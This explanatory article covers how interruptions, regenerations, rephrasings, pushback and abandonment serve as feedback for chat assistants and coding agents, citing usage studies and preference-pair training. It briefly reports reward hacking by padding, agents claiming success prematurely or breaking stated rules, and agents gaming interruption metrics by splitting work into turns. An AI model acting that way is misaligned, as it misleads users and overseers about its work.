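# Interruptions, regenerations and abandoned sessions as feedback for language-model assistants

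## User actions as feedback: what they are and what a log records

People react to a language-model assistant by stopping an answer halfway, asking for another one, rewording the request, or leaving. *Implicit feedback* is evidence about satisfaction that comes from what users do or write during use, without being asked for a rating. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that users give on request, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Learning from behaviour is older than chatbots. Commercial web search engines owe much of their progress to clicks, skipped results, reading time and mouse movements, as Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) note in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) describe how engineers used interruptions and rephrased requests to correct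 misunderstandings by Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Assistants that write text and code give users many more ways to react, but the same reaction can follow a bad answer or a good one.

### One session, event by event

In an invented example, a programmer is using a coding agent, an assistant that can read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. At 14:02:10 the programmer asks the agent to add installation instructions to the README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent reads three files and then starts installing the project. At 14:02:48 the programmer presses stop.

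This is an *interruption*, in which the user stops the assistant before it finishes its turn. A *turn* is one user message together with everything the assistant does in reply before it stops. The log now contains the time of the stop, the three file reads, the install command and any output that had appeared by then, but not the reason for the stop. The programmer may not have wanted anything installed, the file reads may have turned up an older page of instructions that was enough, or the phone may have rung.

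Half a minute later the programmer writes, "Just write the instructions, don't run anything." This is a *rephrasing*, a request for the same thing in different words. Here the log comes close to recording a reason, because the new message states a restriction that the old one lacked. But it doesn't show who was at fault for the first attempt, since the programmer may have thought of the restriction only on seeing the command run. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, gives a sample correction of this kind, in which the user stops the agent, forbids it to use the internet and adds, "I omitted that boundary."

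The agent now writes forty lines of instructions. Eleven seconds after they appear, the programmer presses the retry button. This is a *regeneration*, in which the user asks for a new answer without changing the message. The log records both answers and the time between them. Eleven seconds is too short to read forty lines carefully, so the length alone may have put the programmer off. But a programmer who likes to choose between two drafts would produce the same log.

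The log ends after the second answer, which has fifteen lines. The programmer may have pasted the text into the README, rewritten it by hand, turned to a colleague or closed the laptop. *Abandonment* means that the user leaves without sending another message or stating a verdict, and it is *good abandonment* if the user left because the need was met. A *session* is the run of turns between one user and the assistant from the first message to the last. Usually no log entry marks the user's leaving, so a message can be identified as the last only when no more arrive.

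This session doesn't include *pushback*, a common reaction in which the user sends a message after a turn has ended that corrects the assistant's work, rejects it or reports a failure in it. An example would be the programmer letting the agent finish and then writing that the install command was wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, sorts pushback into those three kinds and counts it separately from interruptions, which it found in 4.5% of turns. Some corrections don't fit clearly into either category. In Claude Code, a user can type a correction while the agent works, and the agent receives it once the running commands finish and can adjust within the same turn, so the user steers the work without halting it.

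### What the records leave out

Logs of coding sessions can be very detailed. Baumann and colleagues gathered almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them, including every message, reply, file edit and command, and the amount of text the model processed. They also matched the sessions to commits, the saved versions of a project's code, and determined whether a person or the agent had written each saved line. Such data could show whether the fifteen lines ever reached the README, which a log of chat messages alone would not record.

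Even a record of what later happened to the code does not show the user's motive. Across the dataset, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, and the share rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. Baumann and colleagues do not treat the higher share as a sign of better work, because the agents may have produced what users wanted more often, or the users may have checked the code less closely.

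Logs leave out much of what goes wrong for users. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and counted a breakdown only when the user's messages revealed one. Their count therefore excludes problems that users noticed but didn't mention, including those where they silently discarded the output or fixed the code by hand. Only 9.33% of the 16,118 breakdowns they counted had a visible resolution, and the logs don't show how the rest ended.

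The same study shows the risk of filling such gaps by guesswork. Tang and colleagues had a language model read the sessions and extract breakdowns, and a second pass rejected nearly half of the 29,896 it extracted. The researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and found two recurring mistakes. The model had flagged behaviour as falling short of a good agent's even though the user had expressed no displeasure, and it had attributed failures to the agent based on files that were not in the log. People who read logs are probably prone to the same mistakes.

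Public data can also omit whole sessions, most likely those that people give up on in disgust. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a rival collection of 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, points out that SWE-chat depends on programmers who install a logging tool and commit its records, which biases the sample towards success. Baumann and colleagues calculated how missing sessions could affect their own SWE-chat figures. The sessions they captured had a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100, as judged by a language model. The true share of abandoned sessions is unknown, but if they made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the mean would drop to 65.9. At 30%, it would drop to 51.2.

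### How an assistant learns from human feedback

Companies collect reactions to measure how well an assistant works and to change it. The usual way to change it is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to the same message and a person marks the better one, which produces a *preference pair*. The company uses many of these pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is and gives it a score. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that companies often include a penalty to keep the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point.

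In the last stage, the reward model scores the answers and no person has to look at each one, so the reward model's errors pass into the assistant. If the people who marked the pairs favored long answers, the assistant can raise its score by padding. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure.

Paid raters may compare answers before a release, or users may compare them afterwards. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how ChatGPT in 2023 asked users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, the same or worse. Pressing the button gave implicit feedback, and answering the question gave explicit feedback. They also report that OpenAI trained reward models on further comparisons and on complaints about false statements sent through ChatGPT's feedback buttons,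 and that these reward models made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

### Few people rate, and they are not typical

Actions such as pressing the stop button are worth interpreting because users rarely rate answers when asked. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from an internal coding assistant at Google. The 372 programmers in their sample gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations had any rating. The sample excluded people who had made ten or fewer requests, and programmers at Google are not typical of all users. But Nam and colleagues' explanation, that people in the middle of a task have no motive to stop and rate the tool, should hold more widely. They also examined the wording of users' next messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns,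 more than thirteen times the share that had ratings.

The few ratings also come disproportionately from certain people and certain moments. In their May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs, and that people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the survey deliberately sought out people who had given feedback, so it cannot be used to estimate how common feedback is. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers an assistant that guides people through recipes and repairs. Its 5,000 rated conversations average 3.44 out of 5, but the ratings cluster at 1 and 5, which fits users rating mainly when they are delighted or annoyed. Users who completed a task gave 4.17 on average and those who never started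 one gave 3.05, which suggests that the score reflects how far people got as well as how good the advice was.

Users' ordinary messages can also contain feedback. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), one researcher read 223 multi-turn conversations from a public chat collection and found 101 reactions to the assistant's work, spread across 77 of the conversations. Thirty-seven of the reactions were repetitions or rephrasings, and only nine were praise. Users seem to respond to an answer in writing mostly when they still want something from it.

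Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user, but it still depends on who reacts and when. Wang and colleagues use copying as an example. People who ask a factual question often copy a good answer into a document, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however pleased they are, so a missing copy cannot be counted as a complaint. *Propensity* is the probability that a user with a given opinion acts on it in a way the log can record, and here it varies with the type of conversation. A company that tries to avoid this problem by simply counting use introduces *engagement bias*, which means scoring an assistant higher because people use it longer or more often, whether or not it served them.

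### Acting on a process under way

A thumbs-up comments on a session without necessarily changing it, whereas pressing stop changes what happens next. The assistant doesn't produce the rest of its answer, but anything it has already done remains in effect. In Claude Code, for example, an interruption leaves finished file changes in place and cannot undo an action outside the machine, such as sending a message. In this respect, pressing stop, and to a lesser degree retrying or correcting, resembles an intervention in an experiment, where someone changes one thing in a running process and watches what follows.

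Unlike a careful experimenter, who chooses at random which runs to alter, users intervene when something prompts them, and only if they are watching. An agent that goes wrong while the programmer is away from the screen doesn't get stopped. Pressing a key also takes less effort than writing a correction, so a tired user may accept an answer they would have corrected in the morning. Sessions with and without interruptions therefore differ in the user's attention and patience as well as in the quality of the answers, and a direct comparison between the two groups can't separate these differences.

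The log also never records what would have happened if the user had acted differently. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general theory in which any human action is a choice among options that reveals a goal. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, shows that they prefer it stopping immediately to whatever it was about to do. In the README case, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done if left alone. It might have finished the installation, cleaned up after itself and produced instructions it had tested. Companies can recover the missing outcome on average through an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the assistant. Such a test can establish which version people interrupt more, but it cannot explain any single interruption.

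Park and colleagues list interruption, abandonment and rephrasing among the signs that help detect a dissatisfied user. For a voice assistant that plays songs, this is often a fair guess, since a person who talks over the reply has usually heard the wrong title. The guess is less reliable when answers are longer and more open-ended. Aliannejadi and colleagues point out that users of generative systems may leave because they have their answer or because they have given up on getting one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats flawed prompts as a separate possible cause of negative feedback, so even an openly negative message may not mean that the answer was poor for the question asked. Every action in the README session, and pushback as well, could come from either a satisfied or a dissatisfied user.

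| Action | A dissatisfied reading | A satisfied reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The assistant was doing something the user did not want. | The part the user needed had already appeared. |
| Regeneration | The first answer was wrong or too long. | The first answer was fine, and the user wanted a second to choose from. |
| Rephrasing | The assistant misunderstood the request. | The answer fitted the request as written and helped the user see what to ask for. |
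| Pushback | The work was faulty and the user wants it repaired. | The work was nearly right and the user is settling the last details. |
| Abandonment | The user gave up. | The user had what they came for (good abandonment). |

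## Stopping a response and interrupting a coding agent

Chat assistants usually show a stop button while they write, and coding agents usually have a key to stop them. In either case, the log records that the user ended a turn early. A user who dislikes a chat answer can ignore it because it is only text. But a coding agent may be rewriting a file or starting an hour-long program, so ignoring it may leave the user with damage to repair.

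### Stopping text and stopping work

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to sort a list in Python. The assistant gives the command in the second line, then starts describing alternatives. One user might press stop at that point because they have the command they need, another because the assistant has misunderstood the question, and a third because they notice a typo in their question. The stop looks the same in all three logs, and the user's next action is more informative. Copying the command and changing the subject suggests that the user was satisfied, while sending an edited question suggests that the assistant misunderstood or the user made a mistake.

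A stop also can't reflect a reader's opinion of sentences they never saw. If a company marked the whole answer as bad, it could penalise opening lines that had satisfied the reader. It could infer at most that the reader didn't want the rest, which may be a mild complaint about length or no complaint at all.

Interrupting a coding agent is probably stronger evidence of a problem than stopping a response, because an interruption can leave the user with a half-changed project and tests that never ran. A user who has merely lost interest can let the agent finish. Some users still interrupt because they have what they need or would rather take the next step themselves, and Anthropic has published figures that roughly indicate how many.

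### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) takes all its figures on interruptions from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. Its other data are individual agent actions taken through Anthropic's public API, which the company cannot link into sessions. The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

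The researchers compared users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Use of full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission for each step, also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

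The two increases are consistent with each other. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, so a user can refuse a bad command without interrupting. Under auto-approval, the command runs without a request for permission, and the user has to interrupt to object. Anthropic therefore describes the change as a different way of supervising, in which experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. On this account, some of the extra interruptions are objections that a newer user would have made by refusing permission.

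The curve could have other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The two ends of the curve may also describe different people. An account opened after 19 September had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's release in February, and most people who disliked the product had left long before that point. The rise from 5% to 9% is therefore weak evidence about how any one person changes with practice.

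Still, the people who interrupt the agent most are also those who use it most and give it the most freedom to act. A company that counted every interruption as a complaint would therefore rate its heaviest users as the least satisfied.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. This drop is compatible with the curve because the curve measures interruptions per turn. Someone who gives the agent fewer and larger jobs can intervene less often in a session and still interrupt a larger share of turns.

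### A longer turn leaves more time to interrupt

Any rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If users interrupt at a constant rate of 1% per minute, however well the agent is doing, the chance that they interrupt a turn lasting *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*).

| Length of turn | Chance of an interruption |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.33% |
| 45 seconds | 0.75% |
| 10 minutes | 9.5% |
| 45 minutes | 36% |

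Users interrupt the ten-minute turn almost thirteen times as often as the 45-second one, even though their patience and the agent's competence are the same, so raw interruption rates can't be used to rank users or models. On the same assumption, an agent that finishes a job in five minutes is interrupted 4.9% of the time, about half as often as one that makes the same number of mistakes per minute but takes ten minutes.

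An agent can also lower its interruption rate by splitting up its work. If it divides a ten-minute job into ten one-minute turns and ends each by asking whether to go on, users interrupt only 1% of turns. The chance of at least one interruption during the whole job is still 9.5%, and the user has nine extra questions to answer. A company that penalises its agent for interruptions, a practice covered in a later section, risks encouraging this behaviour.

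Longer turns leave more time to interrupt, which could account for all of the difference in interruptions between Anthropic's newer and more experienced users. If all turns within each group were equally long and everyone interrupted at the same rate per minute, experienced users' turns would need to last about 1.8 times as long as newer users' to raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%. That is plausible for people who approve everything in advance and hand over larger tasks. Anthropic's report gives turn lengths only for all users together, so it doesn't show whether experienced users' turns were that much longer.

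A fairer comparison divides interruptions by the minutes the agent spent working. A better one takes the turns still running at the start of each minute and calculates the share that users interrupt during that minute. A turn that finishes after two minutes counts for those two minutes and then drops out, because nobody can know whether the user would have interrupted it in the third. Medical researchers use this method when patients leave a trial at different times.

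The minute-by-minute method also shows when interruptions happen, which a single rate can't. Baumann and colleagues looked at the last action before each interruption in SWE-chat. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, that action was the agent presenting a finished plan and preparing to carry it out, although this step makes up only about 0.1% of all actions. Users can judge the plan at that point and easily redirect the agent because it hasn't changed any code, so these interruptions are more like edits to a proposal than emergency stops.

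Even minutes of work are an imperfect measure of exposure, because users aren't always watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few users probably watched turns that long from start to finish.

### The reasons behind interruptions

Anthropic also studied why people interrupt, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Claude read each one with the surrounding session and wrote down a reason. Software grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged some closely related groups and edited their names.

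| Reason that Claude assigned | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| The user supplied missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The listed reasons add up to 68% because Anthropic published only common ones, so the reasons for the other 32% are unknown. If the labels are right, at least 19% of interruptions were not complaints about the work, because the users had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds. At most 49% fall into the two groups that could be complaints, and these groups are mixed. For example, "missing technical context" could mean that the agent overlooked a file it should have read or that the user never mentioned the file.

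These percentages are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for a later study that also used Claude to describe and group conversations, warns against using such groups to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation can belong to only one group, even if several descriptions fit. The appendix adds that when Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, it gives an answer even where the text contains little evidence for one.

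That last problem matters especially for interruptions, because logs often don't record why the user interrupted. According to the February study, its classifications included options such as "not inferable", which should help, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying user sessions to check. The finding that users interrupt for very different reasons is more credible than the exact share reported for each reason.

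The user's next message can sometimes show why they interrupted. One real session in SWE-chat begins much like the README example, but after interrupting, the user repeated the original request word for word. The user therefore probably hadn't changed their mind, and seems to have thought the request was clear enough.

### Far more pushback than interruption

For comparison with Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues calculated rates from the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, which make up about 69% of the almost 18,000 sessions in the September 2026 version. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, about ten times as often. The interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent had written none, some or nearly all of the code that users committed.

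The 4.5% is close to Anthropic's 5% for newer users and half its 9% for experienced ones. Shorter turns may partly explain the lower rate. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 in Anthropic's data, so SWE-chat users had less time to step in. SWE-chat also pools all users' sessions, whereas Anthropic's figures separate users by experience.

The samples differ too. Anthropic measured interactive Claude Code use in general, while SWE-chat contains only sessions from volunteers, and about 16% of those sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes its logging tool. Such early adopters might interrupt more than average, but the dataset also misses abandoned sessions, many of which may well have ended with an interruption.

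The studies disagree even more about how often Claude stops to ask something. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found clarifying questions in only about 3% of turns, fewer than the interruptions. They seem to have counted uses of a special question tool, which would exclude questions Claude wrote at the end of an ordinary reply. If so, part of the gap comes from how the studies defined a question, and similar differences that are harder to spot may affect the interruption rates.

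The rate of pushback needs even more careful interpretation, because a language model decided which messages counted and its instructions define pushback broadly. A user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" counts as correcting the agent, even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. The model was also told to lean towards pushback in uncertain cases if the message contains words such as "undo", "wrong" or "never mind".

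Baumann and colleagues checked the model against 100 messages that people had labelled, and it correctly distinguished pushback from other messages in 79% of cases. Two people working independently agreed on 85 of 90 cases, so people can apply the category consistently and the model is less reliable than they are. If most of the model's errors went in one direction, they could change the measured share of pushback by many percentage points.

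Many users in SWE-chat seem to work by correction, so it would be wrong to say that coding agents fail in nearly half of their turns. The most common type of user, which the study calls the expert nitpicker, keeps the same goal and asks for precise changes to how the agent carries it out. Pushback reached 74% in a group of requests about the visible parts of websites and apps. People often know what spacing or colour they want only when they see the wrong one, so a high rate there may be a normal part of design.

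The figures also depend on which users are in the collection. In the first version of SWE-chat, as cited by Tang and colleagues, users interrupted in 5% of turns and pushed back in 41%. By September the number of code repositories had grown from 205 to 707 and pushback had risen to 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues found no clear trend within the period they studied, so the rise is more likely due to a change in the sample than to the agents suddenly getting worse.

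Baumann and colleagues read the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest success scores and found that interruptions that ended the session were among the most common failures. But the scores came from a language model instructed to weigh the ending heavily and to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign. A correlation between interruptions and low scores would partly reflect those instructions, which makes it harder to use SWE-chat to test whether interruptions predict failure.

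### What users object to

The study of 20,574 sessions helps explain why users push back much more often than they interrupt. Tang and colleagues combined 14,789 sessions that programmers had exported with another logging tool and 5,785 from the first version of SWE-chat, so their results partly rest on the same data as SWE-chat's. Some sessions took place in a code editor and others in a terminal. A language model gave one or more labels to each of the 16,118 breakdowns that the study accepted.

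The most common breakdown, at 38.33%, was an agent breaking a rule the programmer had stated, for example by turning a small database change into a large one. Agents misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95% of breakdowns and misreported their own work in 22.58%, often by claiming success too early. Faulty code accounted for 17.82%.

These faults become visible at different times. A user who is watching can see an agent run a forbidden command and stop it. A false claim that the tests pass usually comes at the end of a turn, and the user finds out later by running them. Interruptions should therefore be a better signal of overstepping than of false reports, which users can object to only by pushing back. A company that relied only on interruptions could train an agent to look careful while it works and still learn little about whether its final summaries are true.

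Users share the responsibility for some of these breakdowns. In 44.10% of the cases where an agent misread the programmer's intention, the labelling model labelled the request as missing something important. For instance, one programmer asked for "pagination" and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The labels for causes are less reliable than those for the kind of breakdown. They agreed with human experts in 72% of a sample, and the experts often disagreed with each other about causes.

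Most breakdowns wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage (90.50% of the labels). If the worst outcome is a few bad edits that they can reverse, users may find it easier to let the agent finish and then send one correction than to watch for the right moment to stop it.

### An experiment on preventing interventions

Observational logs cannot show how many interventions would disappear if agents made fewer mistakes. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, came closer to measuring this with an A/B test at Meta, where thousands of programmers use a coding assistant inside an editor. They first read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a dislike. They sorted the problems into departures from the request, failures in using tools, and reasoning problems such as endless loops, then built classifiers to find them in ordinary sessions. The classifiers found at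 least one problem in about 29% of almost 43,000 sessions from five weeks of use.

Wink is a second program that watches the agent. Every few steps it examines the record, and if it detects one of these problems, it inserts advice into the conversation, such as a reminder not to reread an unchanged file. The user doesn't see the advice, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it. In sessions where Wink intervened once, a language model judged that the agent recovered in 90.93% of them, meaning that the problem didn't return and the agent made clear progress.

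The test lasted 15 days, with half the traffic assigned to Wink. Interventions by engineers per session fell by 4.2%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). This drop is small compared with the recovery rate. Wink acted only in some sessions, and an agent can recover from a loop that its user would not have stopped anyway. Many interventions presumably also have causes that such a program cannot remove, such as a requirement the engineer has not told the agent about.

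Even this result could reflect a change in how long the agent worked. Its working time per session fell by 4.3% in the same test, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.073). If the drop is real, engineers intervened about as often per minute as before. They would still benefit from the shorter working time, but the result would not show that they found less to object to in each minute of work.

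Nanda and colleagues also report an effect in the opposite direction. When an agent has departed from its instructions, Wink's advice can lead it to end the turn and consult the user. The user then has to write another message, even though the agent was right to ask. Reducing interventions is a sensible goal only if the company also checks that the work gets done and that the user isn't answering more questions instead.

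### Do better agents need fewer corrections?

If corrections reflect an agent's quality, they should become rarer as agents improve. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *SWE-Together*. They started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and selected 109 whose tasks they could recreate, including 48 from SWE-chat. A language model played the original user, using a script of what that user had wanted and what had prompted each message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either replied or stayed silent. Each explicit correction counted as 1 and each softer hint as 0.2.

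Seven models attempted every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 63%, and needed the least correction, with an average score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7 had a success rate of 40% and an average correction score of 2.17. Models that succeeded more often tended to need less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models.

The correlation depends heavily on the two ends of the ranking. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation in the published averages is about −0.81. In the middle of the ranking, GLM-5.1 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 (52% against 58%) but needed slightly less correction. Correction counts can probably separate a strong agent from a weak one but are less useful for choosing between similar ones.

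Some of the relationship also follows from the design. The simulated user corrects an agent when its work departs from what the original user wanted, and the success score measures how fully the agent delivered what that user wanted. Real users correct less consistently, because they get tired, fail to notice errors or fix things themselves. The simulated users also couldn't interrupt during a turn. *SWE-Together* supports the idea that better agents receive fewer corrections after their turns, but it doesn't show whether people would interrupt them less.

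When people judged pairs of sessions, one with a simulated user and one with the real user, they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated message can be believable even if the original user would never have sent it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) examines whether simulated users react sensibly when an agent takes a different path.

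They used 89 recorded sessions, most from *SWE-Together*, in which the original user had pushed back at least once. For each session, they recorded what the user wanted, how the user judged whether the agent had delivered it, and what led the user to raise or drop each request. They then ran the task with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat the actions the original user had objected to and the other to avoid them.

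Kim and colleagues scored the agent on the share of goals it met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user needed compared with the real user. They counted each user's messages after the opening request, added one to each count, and multiplied the share by the real user's total divided by the simulated user's. If the real user sent five follow-up messages, the score doubled when the simulated user needed only two and halved when it needed eleven.

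The agent that avoided the disputed actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. This suggests that old pushback is still useful when another agent attempts the task. The test is partly circular, because the simulated user's standards came from the same reactions the agent was told to respect. The result also depended on the simulator. With three other simulator designs, including the one from *SWE-Together*, the same agent won 50.6% to 55.6% of the time, too close to half to rule out chance.

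The simulated users did not always behave like the real ones. In a check by a language model, 52.2% of Kim and colleagues' replays contained at least one request for extra work that the real user never made, and 33.1% contained a request that came too early. Anyone using such replays to estimate how often an agent irritates people would partly be counting the simulator's demands.

Kim and colleagues also asked 16 coding-agent users for their own sessions, then showed them how three agents handled the same work with a simulated user. After reading the replays, 14 changed their ranking of the agents and 10 changed their first choice. The replays are a guess at how another agent would have done, but the study doesn't show that the new rankings were more accurate.

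### Messages sent while the agent works

Interruptions are harder to interpret when users can correct an agent without stopping it, as they can in Claude Code. A user who once had to stop the agent to say "use the other database" can now say so while it keeps working. Anthropic says it continues to invest in this feature.

In an invented example, users interrupt 50 times in 1,000 turns, 30 times to correct the agent and 20 times to end the work. The company then adds mid-turn messages, and users make 20 of the 30 corrections that way. The interruption rate falls from 5% to 3%, although users object to the same things as before. An interruption is also more likely to mean that the user wants the work to end, with the share of such interruptions rising from 40% to 67%.

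Claude Code delivers messages typed during a turn only when the running commands finish, so users still have to interrupt it to raise some objections. A request to rename a function can wait for the current command, but if that command is deleting the wrong folder, the user has to stop the agent. Among users who know about both options, an interruption should therefore indicate more urgency than it did when stopping was the only choice. New users may not know that they can type during a turn, so an interruption could mean something different from a beginner than from an expert.

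Counting every mid-turn message as a correction would overcount corrections, because some messages add a task for later, answer a question the agent raised in passing, or tell it that the user has already fixed something. A log that starts a new turn with every user message would also split a ten-minute run that the user steered with messages into several short turns, which would make the interruption rate per turn look lower.

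For a fair comparison, a company would have to record whether the agent was working when each message arrived, whether the work continued, and what the message asked for. It could then compare all objections per minute of work before and after adding the feature, and report stops separately. Without those details, a fall in interruptions after an update could mean the agent improved or only that users found an easier way to object.

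## Regenerating a response

Regenerating a response produces two answers to the same message that can be compared, whereas an interruption leaves only one unfinished answer. Companies usually train reward models on pairs of this kind. Because the request hasn't changed, any difference in quality should come from the answers. When a user rewords the request instead, the second answer may be better only because the new request was clearer.

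Comparing answers to the same message also helps control for the difficulty of the question, whereas a simple count of complaints would make an assistant look worse just because people asked it harder questions. The usual formula for training reward models shows why. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model gives answer *y* in conversation *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a user prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Because the formula subtracts one score from the other, any effect of difficulty that moves both scores equally cancels out.

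### From the button press to a preference pair

Suppose someone asks for a farewell speech for a colleague and finds the answer stiff. They press retry, and the program sends the model the conversation again without the stiff speech. The model chooses each word partly at random, so it usually writes something different. If the user then continues from the second speech, for example by typing "Add a joke about the coffee machine", the company can mark that speech as better than the first.

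The follow-up message matters because the button press alone shows only that the user wanted another answer, not that they liked it or even read it. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) studied 96 users of a general WhatsApp chatbot that had a "Get Better Answer" button. People who used the chatbot for only one session pressed the button but viewed none of the answers they requested. Preference pairs built from those presses would have marked unread answers as preferred.

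If the user generates four speeches, A to D, and continues the conversation from C, the company can build three pairs in which C, the kept answer, is better than A, B and D. It doesn't learn how A compares with B. All three pairs come from one decision, so a careless choice can produce three wrong labels. Giving each pair a third of the usual weight would stop people who press retry many times from dominating the data.

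This works only if the user can go back to C. The *Product Updates* for AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model writes the story, mention a menu for selecting past retries. ChatGPT once kept earlier versions too, but they later disappeared, as ZhurinovBeket complained in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Another member replied that "Try again" now replaces the previous answer.

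If only the latest answer remains available, the company has to treat D as the one the user kept. A user who liked C best but regenerated once more can't return to it, so stopping at D means either that D was good enough or that the user ran out of patience. A cautious company might use only the rule that the last answer beats the first, which needs fewer assumptions about the answers in between.

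### Other reasons to press retry

Some users regenerate answers they already like. MiniMax writes in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that users of its role-play apps, Talkie and Xingye, regenerate mainly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want to create a perfect moment. Someone who collects three versions of a confession may enjoy all three. In ordinary chat, a user may regenerate an answer to see whether the assistant gives the same one twice.

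Other retries follow a technical failure. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes regularly regenerating GPT-4 answers because the server had returned an error. A company can easily discard a pair that contains an error message. But if the connection drops halfway through a good answer, the truncated text may look finished in the log, and the pair will mostly teach the reward model that complete answers are better.

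The retry may also change the request. According to AI Design Patterns' *ChatGPT's output teardown* (2025), ChatGPT's menu offers "Add details", "More concise", "Search the web" and "Think longer" alongside "Try again". Dartmouth's help page for its own chat service, *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, explains that the interface passes such a choice back to the model. These options reveal more about what the user wanted than a plain retry does. But a user who picks "More concise" has sent a new instruction, so the two answers respond to different requests.

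Sometimes a different model writes the second answer. WaLLM's button, for example, sends the question to a more powerful model. The second answer may then be better only because a stronger model wrote it, even if the user had no complaint about the first. Most pairs of answers may be labelled correctly, but the reward model could learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of what the user disliked.

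Users may also stop regenerating because they have given up. Chai Research's app, where people chat with fictional characters, lets users edit a character's reply. The company takes an edit as a sign that the user is very frustrated after several failed retries. In that case, the last generated answer was another failure, and a better preference pair would mark the user's edited text as preferred and that answer as rejected.

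Finally, two answers may differ only by chance. In *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complains about having to choose between two answers that were practically identical except for a capital letter. A label on such a pair carries almost no information about quality.

Chance can also make a second answer look like an improvement when the model is no better at second attempts. If users regenerated exactly the worst 20% of answers, a new answer from the same model would beat the discarded one 90% of the time, because the discarded answers would on average be at the 10th percentile of quality. Preference pairs that ranked the new answer higher would mostly be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned anything from the first attempt.

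### How often is the last answer better?

A hypothetical mix of users shows how these motives affect the rule "last answer beats first". Suppose 60% of users who regenerate stop once an answer is good enough, 25% are curious and 15% give up. For users who stop when satisfied, the last answer is always better than the first, because they rejected the first and accepted the last. For the other two groups, the last answer is better only half the time, because curious users keep whichever answer comes last and those who give up found every answer unacceptable. The rule is then right in 80% of cases (0.60 + 0.125 + 0.075).

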